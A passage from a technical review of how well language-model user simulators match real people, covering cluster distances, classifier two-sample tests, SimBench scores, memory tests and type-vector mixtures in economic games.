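| GPT-5.4 and UserLM | 0.257 | 0.248 | 0.401 | 0.411 |
| gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.297 | 0.572 | 0.545 |

For fixed clusters, the JS of an equal mixture is never higher than the average JS of the two simulators, so a mixture is a safe choice for a developer who doesn't know which simulator is better. But it beats the better simulator only if the two have different faults, and most pairs don't. When the researchers compared all 24 simulators with one another on both tasks, 30 per cent of the 552 comparisons gave a JS below 0.10. The simulators were often much closer to one another than any of them was to real users. UserLM was the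 most distinctive, with an average JS of 0.41 from the others.

Mixing also can't produce behaviour that both simulators lack. Even the best mixture on coding was still 0.226 from real users.

### The baseline and the puzzling KL values

The baseline on coding is 0.028 and the chance formula gives 0.025, so sampling error accounts for nearly all of it. The baseline on writing, 0.020, is lower than the formula predicts, possibly because the researchers matched the two groups by goal, which makes them more alike than two independent samples.

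The baseline also supports the earlier explanation that heavy smoothing made the published KL values too small to be consistent with the JS values. For two very similar distributions, KL is about four times JS, so sampling error alone should produce a KL of about 0.10 between the groups of real users, but the published figure for coding is 0.025.

Adding the smoothing constant of 1/*k* to each count would make little difference to the baseline. Adding it to each share and then rescaling gives:

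*p*′ = (*p* + 1/*k*) / 2

This halves every difference between *p* and *q*. Small KL values scale roughly with the square of the difference, so the expected KL would fall to about a quarter of 0.10, which matches the published 0.025. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) uses the same formula for KL, and leaves JS unsmoothed, in a test on generated weather reports. Elsewhere it also uses the clustering method of Mehri and colleagues. Mehri and colleagues therefore probably smoothed the shares in the same way, though this is an inference.

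Smoothing of this strength would make forward KL much less sensitive to missing behaviour, so the complete loss of a behaviour would hardly stand out. If 1 per cent of real users fall into a cluster, that cluster would add 0.011 to forward KL when the simulator never produces such users, and 0.008 when it produces them a tenth as often as it should.

### How the researchers checked the method

In an "odd-one-out" study, 15 annotators each saw 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, which shows that people also find descriptions in the same cluster similar. But the annotators never saw the conversations, so the study doesn't show whether the descriptions were accurate. Many of the sets may also have been easy, because the odd one could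 come from any other cluster. A harder test would take it from a neighbouring cluster, since the 500 clusters may draw finer distinctions between users than people can.

The researchers then changed parts of the method and checked whether the simulators' ranking stayed the same. They measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical.

| What they changed | Rank correlation |
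|---|---|
| Embedding model | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| Clustering algorithm | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Number of clusters (50 to 2,000, compared with 500) | 0.94 to 1.00 |

The ranking doesn't depend on having exactly 500 clusters. But high correlations are easier to get when the simulators range from Gemini 3.1 Pro to a model with under a billion parameters, and they are weak evidence for the order of the top few. The same model, Qwen3.5-122B, also wrote the descriptions in all of these tests, played the assistant, and was one of the 24 simulators. If it describes some kinds of user badly, the ranking could be wrong in the same way every time, and changing the embedding or the clusters wouldn't reveal the error.

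A third check embedded the conversations themselves instead of their descriptions. For GPT-5.4, this reduced JS from 0.248 to 0.054 on coding and from 0.479 to 0.282 on writing. Claude Haiku 4.5's JS fell from 0.427 to 0.042 on coding, close to what sampling error alone would give. Mehri and colleagues argue that raw text makes simulators look better than they are because its embedding mostly reflects the topic, and the topics match by design. This is plausible, but the larger distance isn't necessarily more accurate, because the model that writes the descriptions could exaggerate small differences, for example by calling a user "enthusiastic" because of a single "thanks".

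On raw coding conversations, UserLM had a JS of 0.170, the worst of all 24 simulators, but it ranked seventh best when the researchers used descriptions instead. One possible reason is that it tends to wander from the user's goal, as in the realsim example where it invented a patient. The descriptions can't capture this because they deliberately leave out the subject of the conversation.

Finally, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell real from simulated users by their embedded descriptions. It was 90.9 to 99.6 per cent accurate, depending on the simulator and task, and was usually more accurate for simulators with a larger JS. The embeddings therefore differ clearly between real and simulated users. But the classifier could have relied on any consistent difference, including one caused by the new assistant. The researchers also don't report its accuracy at telling apart two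 groups of real users, which should be about 50 per cent.

The classifier result is further evidence that the clusters lose information. Accuracy of 96.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.93 between the embedding distributions. The JS of 0.246 for the clusters implies a total variation distance of at most 0.70 between the cluster distributions.

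None of these checks tests whether the method detects a known fault. Zhou and colleagues planted faults in simulators to test existing evaluation methods, but they did not include this method.

### Later uses with newer models

In October 2026, Triaridis and colleagues used the method to test a remedy for uniform behaviour. GPT-5-mini compared small batches of real coding conversations and listed ways the users differed. The researchers merged these into 84 attributes and measured how often each occurred and which occurred together. For each new conversation, they drew a combination of attributes based on these frequencies and instructed the simulator to behave accordingly. They compared this with giving the simulator a random persona from a large public collection, limited to personas suited to coding.

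The table shows JS on coding. Coverage is the share of clusters containing real users that also contain at least one simulated user.

| Simulator | JS, goal only | JS, persona | JS, attributes | Coverage, goal only | Coverage, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.309 | 63% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.298 | 39% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.607 | 0.617 | 0.328 | 40% | 78% |
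| GPT-4o | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.366 | 30% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.532 | 46% | 56% |

Personas usually made the match with real users slightly worse. Drawing attributes at realistic frequencies improved the match for every model, though far less for GPT-5 mini than for the others. With these attributes, GPT-4o, from 2024, came closer to real users than GPT-5.5 did without them. So the models can produce much of the missing behaviour when instructed to, but they don't produce it often enough otherwise.

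JS values from the two papers aren't comparable, even though the method and the 5,000 real conversations are the same. Triaridis and colleagues used a different assistant, GPT-5.4, and had to reconstruct the users' goals because the original ones weren't in the public data. GPT-5.5's JS of 0.517 therefore doesn't mean that it is a worse simulator than GPT-5.4, which scored 0.248 in May.

Another remedy is to write a better description of each user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, trained a small model to read a real conversation and describe the user's task and behaviour. A simulator acts on the description, and a judge then compares the simulated conversation with the real one and explains what the description failed to convey. The small model revises the description and learns to write the improved version at the first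 attempt. This training raised the average fidelity score for a single simulation from 3.41 to 4.95 out of 10. Descriptions by GPT-5.5, which had no such training, scored 3.90.

To test whether the descriptions also preserved variety, the researchers applied the clustering method to 700 conversations, with GPT-5.4 mini as the simulator. JS was 0.389 when the untrained model described only the task and 0.315 when it also described the user's behaviour. The best trained versions reached 0.270 and 0.273.

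These values can't be compared with the earlier ones either. With 700 conversations and 500 clusters, the chance formula gives 0.18. The formula isn't reliable with fewer than two conversations per cluster in each group, so much of the remaining 0.27 could be sampling error, and there is no human–human baseline to check this against. Of the 700 "original" conversations, 200 were simulated, so the test only partly measures closeness to real people.

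Each description also came from the conversation that the simulator then had to reproduce. In a separate test with 147 people, the researchers took the description from a different conversation with the same person. Every trained version did slightly better with this than with a stranger's description, but much worse than with a description from the original conversation. A description of how someone behaved in one conversation is evidently only a modest guide to how they will behave in the next.

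## Training a classifier to tell real from simulated behaviour

Comparing labels or clusters reveals only the differences captured by the chosen description of the behaviour, but a classifier two-sample test can work without such a description. Researchers train a classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones, then measure its accuracy on conversations it hasn't seen. If the two populations are identical, no classifier can do better than guessing.

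### How the test works

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure. The shop would label 500 real and 500 simulated conversations by source, shuffle them, train a classifier on 800 and measure its accuracy on the other 200. A classifier that guesses gets about 100 of the 200 right, and more than 111 only about once in twenty attempts. An accuracy of 56 per cent or more is therefore reasonable evidence that real and simulated conversations differ.

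The shop has to balance the number of training conversations, which improve the classifier, against the number of test conversations, which make it easier to tell a small advantage from luck. It should also keep all of one customer's conversations in the same set. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising individual customers.

The classifier can help explain a difference as well as detect it. The shop can read the conversations that the classifier labelled most confidently, or check which features it used.

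### From accuracy to total variation distance

The best possible classifier assigns each sample to whichever source produces such samples more often. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, show how its accuracy depends on the total variation distance:

Best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

In the earlier example of reactions to an answer, 5 per cent of real customers and 40 per cent of simulated ones responded with praise. Every other reaction was more common among real customers. The best classifier therefore labels praise as simulated and everything else as real. It correctly labels 95 per cent of the real customers and 40 per cent of the simulated ones, or 67.5 per cent overall. The total variation distance was 0.35, and (1 + 0.35)/2 is also 0.675.

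An actual classifier may fall short of the best one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound:

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

Suppose the classifier's only input is whether a customer complained. Its best strategy is to label complaints as real and everything else as simulated. This correctly classifies 20 per cent of real customers and 98 per cent of simulated ones. The overall accuracy of 59 per cent implies a distance of at least 0.18, about half the true value. Low accuracy can therefore result from a good simulator or a poor classifier.

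Accuracy can also miss a rare fault. Suppose 20 of 1,000 simulated test conversations contain a phrase that appears in none of the 1,000 real ones. A classifier that labels only those 20 as simulated is right 51 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. But if real and simulated customers used the phrase equally often, the chance of all 20 being simulated would be about one in a million. Classifiers usually label a sample as simulated when the estimated probability that it is simulated exceeds one half, and *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) shows that this cutoff can be a poor choice for detecting a difference.

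### Why people miss what a classifier finds

A classifier labels one sample at a time, but because it has learned from many samples of both kinds, it can use patterns that a human judge reading a single conversation can't see. Suppose all simulated customers are polite and only 60 per cent of real ones are. A classifier can learn that a polite customer is probably simulated and a rude one is certainly real. With equal numbers of real and simulated customers, it will be right 70 per cent of the time, even if every simulated conversation is flawless.

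Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, observed this effect in a small pre-ChatGPT model that replied to Reddit comments. Twenty crowdworkers rated how typical each reply was. At the model's normal temperature, a classifier using only these ratings separated human from model replies with 72 per cent accuracy. Lowering the temperature made the replies less varied by keeping the model to its most likely wording. The replies then seemed almost human, and accuracy fell to 54 per cent. But when the classifier also used the probability the model assigned to each reply, lowering the temperature raised accuracy slightly, from 72 to 75.5 per cent.

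### Orange's simulated customers

The clearest comparison of classifiers, model judges and people comes from a November 2026 study of technical support by Veyret and colleagues at Orange, the French telecommunications company. They had 87,677 real conversations between customers and human advisers for training and 4,871 more for testing. The conversations averaged 20 turns. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of the customer's role and another of the adviser's.

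The researchers fine-tuned six small models, ranging from 135 million to about a billion parameters, to play either role. To simulate a whole conversation, each model wrote both sides, switching roles at every turn. GPT-4o-mini did the same from the role descriptions alone, without fine-tuning.

The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier to separate real from simulated text, with a new classifier for every simulator. The first was mmBERT, a small pre-trained language model that reads the text in order. The second counted words and phrases of up to three words. The third did the same after GPT-4.1-mini had translated everything into polite English.

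GPT-4o-mini also rated the customers' coherence from 0 to 5. Sixteen volunteers from the company compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real, and cast 333 votes. The researchers converted the votes into ratings on the Elo system from chess, in which a larger gap means the higher-rated side should win more often.

| Customer | mmBERT accuracy, whole conversations | mmBERT accuracy, single messages | Coherence (model judge) | Realism (people, Elo) |
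|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | – | 4.52 | 1,111 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 97.7% | 77.9% | 4.82 | 1,103 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8% | 80.0% | 4.77 | 992 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 98.6% | 63.6% | 4.43 | 947 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 92.9% | 4.98 | 845 |

The volunteers could hardly tell Qwen's conversations from real ones. A gap of 8 Elo points means the real conversation should win about 51 per cent of comparisons. Yet mmBERT was right 97.7 per cent of the time, which requires a total variation distance of at least 0.95. The volunteers were at a disadvantage because they had seen only three real examples beforehand and had no training on simulated conversations. With five kinds of conversation to compare, 333 votes also leave only about 33 for each pairing, too few to rule out a modest preference for real customers.

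The model judge rated GPT-4o-mini the most coherent, while the classifiers identified it every time and people found it the least realistic. The judge was GPT-4o-mini itself, so it may have favoured its own writing. But it also rated real customers below Qwen and Llama, much as CoCoEval's model judge rated real speakers below simulated ones for consistency. The volunteers also ranked coherence differently from realism, placing GPT-4o-mini third for coherence, above Llama and Gemma.

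### Single messages and whole conversations

Accuracy was much lower when the simulator wrote only one customer message in a real conversation. For Gemma, mmBERT was right 63.6 per cent of the time, which shows only that the distance is at least 0.27. Accuracy was low partly because many real messages are as short as "ok" or "merci" and contain little evidence. A whole conversation has about ten customer messages, so a classifier can combine small clues. If it could make ten independent guesses, each with the single-message accuracy of 77.9 per cent for Qwen, a majority vote would be right about 97 per cent of the time, close to the 97.7 per cent that mmBERT achieved on whole conversations.

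The same calculation for Gemma gives 80 per cent, well below the actual 98.6. Gemma's conversations must therefore contain faults that do not show up in single messages, perhaps because the model has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. The volunteers' low opinion of Gemma fits this explanation. Testing only single messages would have led a developer to choose the wrong simulator.

However, some of the faults in whole conversations may be the adviser's, since the model played both sides. When GPT-4o-mini played the adviser and Qwen remained the customer, all three classifiers reached 100 per cent accuracy. The extra accuracy must therefore come from the new adviser's messages or from Qwen's reactions to them. A fairer test would show the classifier only the customer's messages, although those would still depend on what the adviser asks.

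### Accuracy near 100 per cent

The conversation-level scores are a weak basis for ranking simulators. They are all consistent with a test set of about 500 conversations, which would mean that mmBERT made about 11 mistakes with Qwen, 7 with Gemma and 1 with Llama. The difference of four mistakes between Qwen and Gemma could easily be luck. The volunteers' results put Llama and Gemma in the opposite order to mmBERT's.

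High accuracy also doesn't show that the difference matters. Suppose 90 per cent of simulated customers end their first message with a full stop and 10 per cent of real ones do. A classifier that checks only for that full stop will be right 90 per cent of the time. The difference is real, but it is unlikely to affect how a support agent handles the customer's problem.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained classifiers to tell real photographs from computer-generated ones. The classifiers separated the two almost perfectly, however good or bad the generated images looked, because all the generated images contained a faint checkerboard pattern. The researchers then gave the classifiers features from a network trained to recognise objects in natural photographs, which made the results more useful for comparing image generators.

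They also suggested recording the classifier's accuracy throughout training. The classifier may eventually reach 100 per cent accuracy on each of two simulators, but it should get there sooner on the one with the more obvious fault, so the area under the training curve can still rank them. Veyret and colleagues report only the final accuracy.

Orange's real conversations may also contain artefacts that a classifier can detect. To protect customers, the researchers replaced names and addresses, sometimes clumsily. In one conversation, an adviser's sentence contains a full street address where the original must have had a general word. The fine-tuned models learned from text like this, but GPT-4o-mini did not, which may have made its output easier to identify. The study doesn't test this.

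### Translating everything into polite English

Orange used translation as its own check for trivial cues. Translation should remove typing errors, missing accents and differences in politeness, but the word-counting classifier's accuracy fell surprisingly little, by about 2 percentage points on average. It fell from 97.5 to 96.1 per cent for Qwen's whole conversations, and from 90.4 to 86.6 per cent for GPT-4o-mini's single messages.

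Spelling and manners therefore can't be the main explanation. But some other superficial cues would survive translation, including the length of a conversation and the strange addresses. The translating model may also change real and simulated text differently, for example by tidying one more than the other.

Another approach is to remove the cues from the simulator's output, but this can make the simulation worse in other ways. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open-weight models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier told these replies from human ones with at least 85 per cent accuracy. The clues included toxicity on all three platforms, and hashtags and emojis on X. The researchers then generated 20 replies at a time and kept the one that was hardest to identify as AI-written.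 Their best methods lowered accuracy to between 70 and 80 per cent, but replies chosen this way were less similar in meaning to what the person had written.

### Showing the classifier only behaviour

Researchers can also give the classifier measurements of behaviour instead of the text. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), Chopra, Ghate and colleagues reduced each user's side of a customer-service conversation to 19 numbers, including average message length, the share of very short messages, and how often the user asks for clarification or pushes back. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, separated real users from ordinary simulated ones with 92.4 to 98.8 per cent accuracy. The simulators were DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3-Next-80B.

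These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the test data appear to contain three real conversations for every simulated one. Labelling every user as real would therefore be right 75 per cent of the time. But the classifier also did well on a measure that the imbalance doesn't affect. Given a random real user and a random simulated one, it gave the real user the higher probability of being human in 94 to 100 per cent of cases.

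Restricting the input neither solved the problem of near-perfect accuracy nor stopped the classifier from relying on simple cues. Mehri and colleagues had the same accuracy problem with their classifier of behaviour descriptions. For DeepSeek-V3.1 in the retail tasks, three features related to message length accounted for two thirds of the classifier's decisions, by a standard measure of importance. People wrote 9 words per message and the simulator wrote 55. This difference does at least matter, since an agent that receives 55 words at once has less need to ask questions.

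*Just Be Human* (2026) trains a classifier to tell people from language models without using writing style. Both answer questions from experiments on cognitive biases, and the classifier sees only the numbers or options they choose. In each round, the researchers test it on a model absent from its training data, so it can't succeed just by recognising one model's habits. This method suits experiments with fixed answers better than open conversation.

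A behavioural classifier becomes less trustworthy once developers optimise simulators against it. Chopra and colleagues searched automatically for persona instructions that made simulated users look human to their classifier. Because the search might exploit the classifier's blind spots, they also rewarded personas for covering the range of real behaviour. On WildChat tasks, the classifier gave the resulting users an average probability of being human of 0.990, almost the same as for real users (0.989). But they scored only 49.7 per cent on a separate measure of how closely their average behaviour matched people's, compared with 81.4 per cent for a held-out group of real users. The classifier had learned to detect the original simulator's faults, and the new simulator had different ones.

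### CUE's two scores

In their October 2026 study, Kantharuban and Mueller report two classifier scores for each simulator, one based on behaviour and one on text. Their own simulator, CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings), turns a recorded conversation into 1,024 numbers that represent the user's behaviour and style. A small model translates these numbers into up to 15 written instructions. Any language model can then play the user by following the instructions, guided by eight examples from other conversations. CUE can also generate new sets of numbers to create users who aren't in the recordings.

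The behavioural score uses the same 19 features as Chopra and colleagues. The researchers train a random forest once, on real users and a simulator without personas, and then apply it unchanged to every other simulator. The score is the average probability of being human that the forest assigns. Because the classifier stays the same, it can rank simulators that a newly trained one would correctly label as simulated every time. But it has learned only the faults of the simulator it was trained on. Kantharuban and Mueller warn that a score above 0.5 need not mean a better match with people.

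For the text score, Claude Sonnet 5 reads a real and a simulated conversation and picks the real one, after seeing four examples of each kind. It judges 60 pairs, each in both orders. The score is the distance between 0.5 and the share of choices in which the judge picked the simulated conversation, so 0 is best and 0.5 is worst. The score doesn't show the direction of the difference, so it is 0.12 whether the judge is right 62 per cent of the time or 38 per cent of the time.

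The table gives the results on airline and retail tasks. "Persona Policies" is Chopra and colleagues' method, and all the other personas came from the recorded conversation.

| Method | GPT-5.4 Mini: behaviour (higher is better) | GPT-5.4 Mini: text (lower is better) | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: behaviour | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | – | 0.44 | – | 0.38 |
| RealUserSim | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
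| CUE | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Persona Policies | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.17 |

Persona Policies has an unfair advantage on the behavioural score because its developers optimised it for the same 19 features, and Kantharuban and Mueller trained it on the test tasks. With Gemini, Persona Policies leads CUE by a wide margin on behaviour but trails it slightly on text.

The two scores disagree even more about UserLM, a small model trained to write like a user. When the simulators based on Llama 3.1 8B played newly sampled users, UserLM had the highest behavioural score, 0.56 compared with CUE's 0.48. Its text score was 0.41, nearly as bad as using no persona. Claude presumably recognised it about nine times in ten, using cues in the text that the 19 features don't measure.

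## Results from games, experiments, memory tests and surveys

Behaviour in a game or an experiment is usually already a choice or a number, so researchers can compare people with simulated participants directly, without labelling conversations or training a classifier. But each task has its own scale, so distances between the two groups are hard to compare across tasks.

### Getting the effect right and the distribution wrong

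In an October 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues ran nine business experiments on 11 models, including versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen, using much the same instructions the human participants had received. The human data came from a 2023 project in which several research groups repeated well-known experiments from the journal *Management Science*. A model reproduced an experiment if its data showed the original effects in the same direction and results that strong had less than a 1 per cent probability of arising by chance.

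By this standard, Qwen2.5 72B reproduced seven of the nine experiments and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B reproduced three. But a model can pass such a test without behaving much like people. In one experiment, participants order stock before they know demand, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Unsold goods are worthless. A high-profit product costs 3 francs and sells for 12, so the most profitable order is 225 units. A low-profit product costs 9 francs and sells for 12, so the most profitable order is 75. People tend to order too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one.

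| | Average order, high profit | Average order, low profit | Wasserstein distance from people, high profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable order | 225 | 75 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 147 | 144 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 184 | 171 | 85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 117 | 110 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 164 | 150 | 35 |

All four models reproduced both effects. GPT-3.5 did so even though its average orders for the two products differed by less than 3 units. The tests only check whether the average order is below 225 for one product and above 75 for the other, so a simulator that ignored the costs and always ordered about 150 would pass. GPT-4 passed, but its orders for the high-profit product would have to change by an average of 85 units to match the human orders.

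A forecasting experiment has the same weakness. It measures how strongly people adjust their forecast after an error, where 0 means not at all and 1 means by the full error. The best value is 0 when the underlying demand is stable and 0.94 when it keeps shifting. People overreact in the stable case (0.59) and underreact slightly in the shifting one (0.89). GPT-4 also overreacted in the first case (0.16) and underreacted in the second (0.33), although it adjusted far less than people did in both. All 11 models reproduced this pattern, which is weak evidence that they behave like people if almost any middling response would produce it.

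A model can also come close to people's overall choices without reproducing an experiment's effects. In a queueing experiment, participants learned how long they would have to wait for a product and decided whether to buy it. For a yes-or-no choice, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two purchase rates. When some of the buyers knew the product's quality, the distance between Llama 3.3 70B's choices and people's was only 0.04. Yet the model reproduced neither of the original effects, which concern how buyers judge quality from the length of the wait. Its simulated buyers treated a two-week wait as a good sign but almost never bought when the wait was three weeks or more.

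### Splitting the mismatch into average and spread

A large Wasserstein distance doesn't show what is wrong with a simulator. To find out, Zhang and colleagues compare the mean (μ) and the standard deviation (σ, a measure of spread) of the two distributions:

Mean mismatch = |μ_model − μ_human|

Dispersion mismatch = |σ_model − σ_human|

For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the best models in the study, the researchers attribute more than 70 per cent of the Wasserstein distance to dispersion in four of the nine experiments, including those on stock and forecasting. People's stock orders covered a wide range, while even the strong models kept to a few values. A wrong average was the larger problem in the queueing experiment and one of the auctions, and the results of the other experiments were mixed.

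These percentages are only a rough guide, because the two mismatches don't add up to the Wasserstein distance. In the earlier example, four people sent 2, 4, 6 and 12 messages and a simulator always sent 6. The distance was 3, but the standard deviations differ by 3.7. An exact split is possible if the gaps between the sorted values are squared before averaging:

Average squared gap = (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)² + 2σ_Pσ_Q(1 − *r*)

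Here *r* is the correlation between the two sorted lists, and the last term measures any remaining difference in shape. For a simulator that always sends 7 messages, the squared gaps are 25, 9, 1 and 25, which average 15. The wrong mean contributes 1 and the missing spread contributes 14, or 93 per cent. The shape term is zero because this simulator has no spread.

The split is useful to a developer because the two faults respond to different remedies. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama to explain its reasoning before each decision, this mainly changed the averages. In a second stock-ordering experiment, average orders rose from 9.2 to 10.0 under one payment scheme and from 7.9 to 9.5 under the other, which brought them closer to the human averages. The spread improved in only a few experiments. Llama's explanations suggest a reason. The more often it justified repeating its previous decision,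 the larger its distance from people tended to be, whereas people kept adjusting to recent events even when this didn't improve their results.

Raising the temperature widened the spread. The researchers tried 144 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings with Qwen2.5 32B, and tuning reduced the distance by 12 to 76 per cent, depending on the experiment. But at high temperatures the model often failed to give a usable answer in three attempts. The best settings also differed between experiments, and the researchers could identify them only by comparing the results with human data. The improvement therefore doesn't show how closely Qwen would match people in an experiment not yet run with them.

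### SimBench and its score

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, put 20 datasets on a common scale. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, gambles, moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. Every question is multiple-choice, and a model has to predict what share of a given group chose each option. The score compares the model's total variation distance from people with that of uniform guessing (U), which gives every option the same share:

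S = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)]

A perfect prediction scores 100 and uniform guessing scores 0. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score. The next table applies the formula to two invented questions with four options each.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers (%) | 70, 20, 10, 0 | 30, 25, 25, 20 |
| Model's prediction (%) | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 20, 25, 25, 30 |
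| Distance between model and people | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Distance between guessing and people | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Score | 78 | −100 |

The model is equally far from people on both questions, but people's answers to question 2 are so evenly divided that guessing is hard to beat. If the answers were split exactly evenly, the formula would divide by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance between guessing and people across the whole dataset. If these two questions made up a dataset, that average would be 0.25 and the model would score 60 on each.

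Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had the highest score of 45 models as of October 2025, at 40.80. This means its predictions were roughly 59 per cent as far from people's answers as uniform guesses were. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly with it, to 39.46.

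Models predicted stated opinions and self-descriptions better than choices between gambles or answers to moral dilemmas. This matters for simulated partners, which have to act as well as express opinions, though many of the choices in SimBench are hypothetical. Part of the drop could come from how scores are scaled. If people split 60 to 40 between two gambles, guessing an even split is off by only 0.10, so in a dataset full of such questions a small error lowers the score by many points. Even the best models often did worse than guessing on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies. Hu and colleagues suggest that assistant training discourages manipulative or conspiratorial answers.

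Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with the assistants built from them. Assistant training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered it where opinion was most divided. This qualifies the finding by Binz and colleagues that such training makes models less human-like. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters but asked the assistants to state percentages.

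Because models answer SimBench with percentages, a good score is evidence only that a model can describe how a population divides, which is easier than simulating the individuals in it. In Özkan's Turkish study, the same model described a varied population but produced characters who mostly chose the same option.

The predictions were usually worse for specific groups. The score fell by 1.2 points when the question was about one gender and by 9.9 points when it was about people with a given level of religious practice. These drops are probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose questions on which groups differed strongly.

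### Memory tests

A simulated student who never forgets anything is a poor test of a teaching system. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tests included repeating lists of digits, retelling a story and answering questions about a map that was no longer visible. Their similarity score, described earlier, is 1 minus the range-adjusted Wasserstein distance.

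When given only the task, every model repeated lists of 20 digits without a mistake. People managed 6.9 digits on average, and the similarity between models and people was just 0.32. Telling the models to behave like people with limited memory made little difference in most cases. For example, it raised GPT-5.4's average similarity across the ten tests from 0.63 to 0.64.

Restricting the models' memory worked better. Wang and colleagues let each model store up to four short notes while reading the material, then had it answer from the notes alone. Average similarity rose to 0.74 for GPT-5.4, from 0.60 to 0.87 for the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B, and only from 0.60 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6.

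Some of the similarity scores are misleadingly high. With the notes, Llama 3 8B could not repeat a single list of digits, yet it scored 0.68, more than twice as high as a model with perfect recall, because the human average is much closer to 0 digits than to 20. Two other models averaged exactly 7.00 digits and both scored 0.93, which suggests that they recalled seven digits in every run. If so, a simulated population with no variety scored only 0.07 below perfect.

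Models can also reach a human-like score by making different mistakes. People's wrong answers had the right number of digits 55 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for models told about limited memory. These models typically repeated the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle, which people rarely did. Models with notes often left off the end of the list. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for models told about limited memory and 94 per cent for those with notes.

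The researchers also showed GPT-5.4 the complete results of five human participants. This made it more human-like on the same test, but showing it results from a different memory test hardly helped. GPT-5.4 had apparently learned what human results on one test look like, but nothing about human memory that it could apply to other tests.

### Type vectors and the problem with a fitted match

Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) use human data much more extensively in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*. They give GPT-4.1 a type vector, which is a short list of traits with levels, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", and ask it to play a game. The five traits are altruism, risk aversion, fairness, trust and strategic sophistication. Each has five levels, so there are 3,125 possible types.

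The human data consist of 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, mostly students who played economic games in class. The decisions cover ten roles from eight games, which involve tasks such as dividing money with another player or contributing to a shared fund. When given no traits, GPT-4.1 concentrated on one or two choices in most roles, while people's choices varied widely.

The researchers then mixed the types, choosing weights for each role (each type's share of the simulated population) that minimised the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human choices. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough for a close match in most roles. When the researchers used the best combination of traits for each role, the simulated choices were often as close to the full human data as those of a random sample of 1,000 people.

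The match is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Suppose 40 per cent of people give nothing to the other player, 50 per cent give half and 10 per cent give everything. If GPT-4.1 has one type for each choice, weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 produce a distance of zero. Other weights would match equally well an imaginary population in which almost everybody gives everything. The match shows that the model can make each choice when it has the right traits, but the frequencies of those choices come from the human data.

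The weights also differ between roles. The mixture could be mostly cautious players for one game and mostly reckless ones for another, even if the same people had played both. Testing the weights on more players of the same game would reveal little, because with so much data the new players' choices would be distributed almost exactly like the old ones. Testing whether the weights can predict behavior requires a game that wasn't used to choose them.

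Jackson and colleagues ran a test of this kind for individuals. They took people who had played at least five roles, found the type that best matched each person's choices in all but one role, and used it to predict the choice in the remaining role. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the game being predicted. Using a randomly selected person's choice as the prediction gave an error 1.43 times that of the model.

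This is better evidence because the type had to work in a game with different rules. The figure of 1.11 is somewhat optimistic, though, because it uses whichever number of traits predicted each game best. A random person's choice is also an easy baseline to beat. Predicting the median choice for everyone would give an error between 0.71 and 1.43 on the same scale, which is between half and all of the baseline's error.

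The traits seem to work similarly in newer models. Jackson and colleagues measured how each trait affected choices in each role for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). These effects correlated with those for GPT-4.1 at 0.83 to 0.88. They did not test the mixtures on the newer models, which may not match the human distributions as closely.

### Predicting games with new rules

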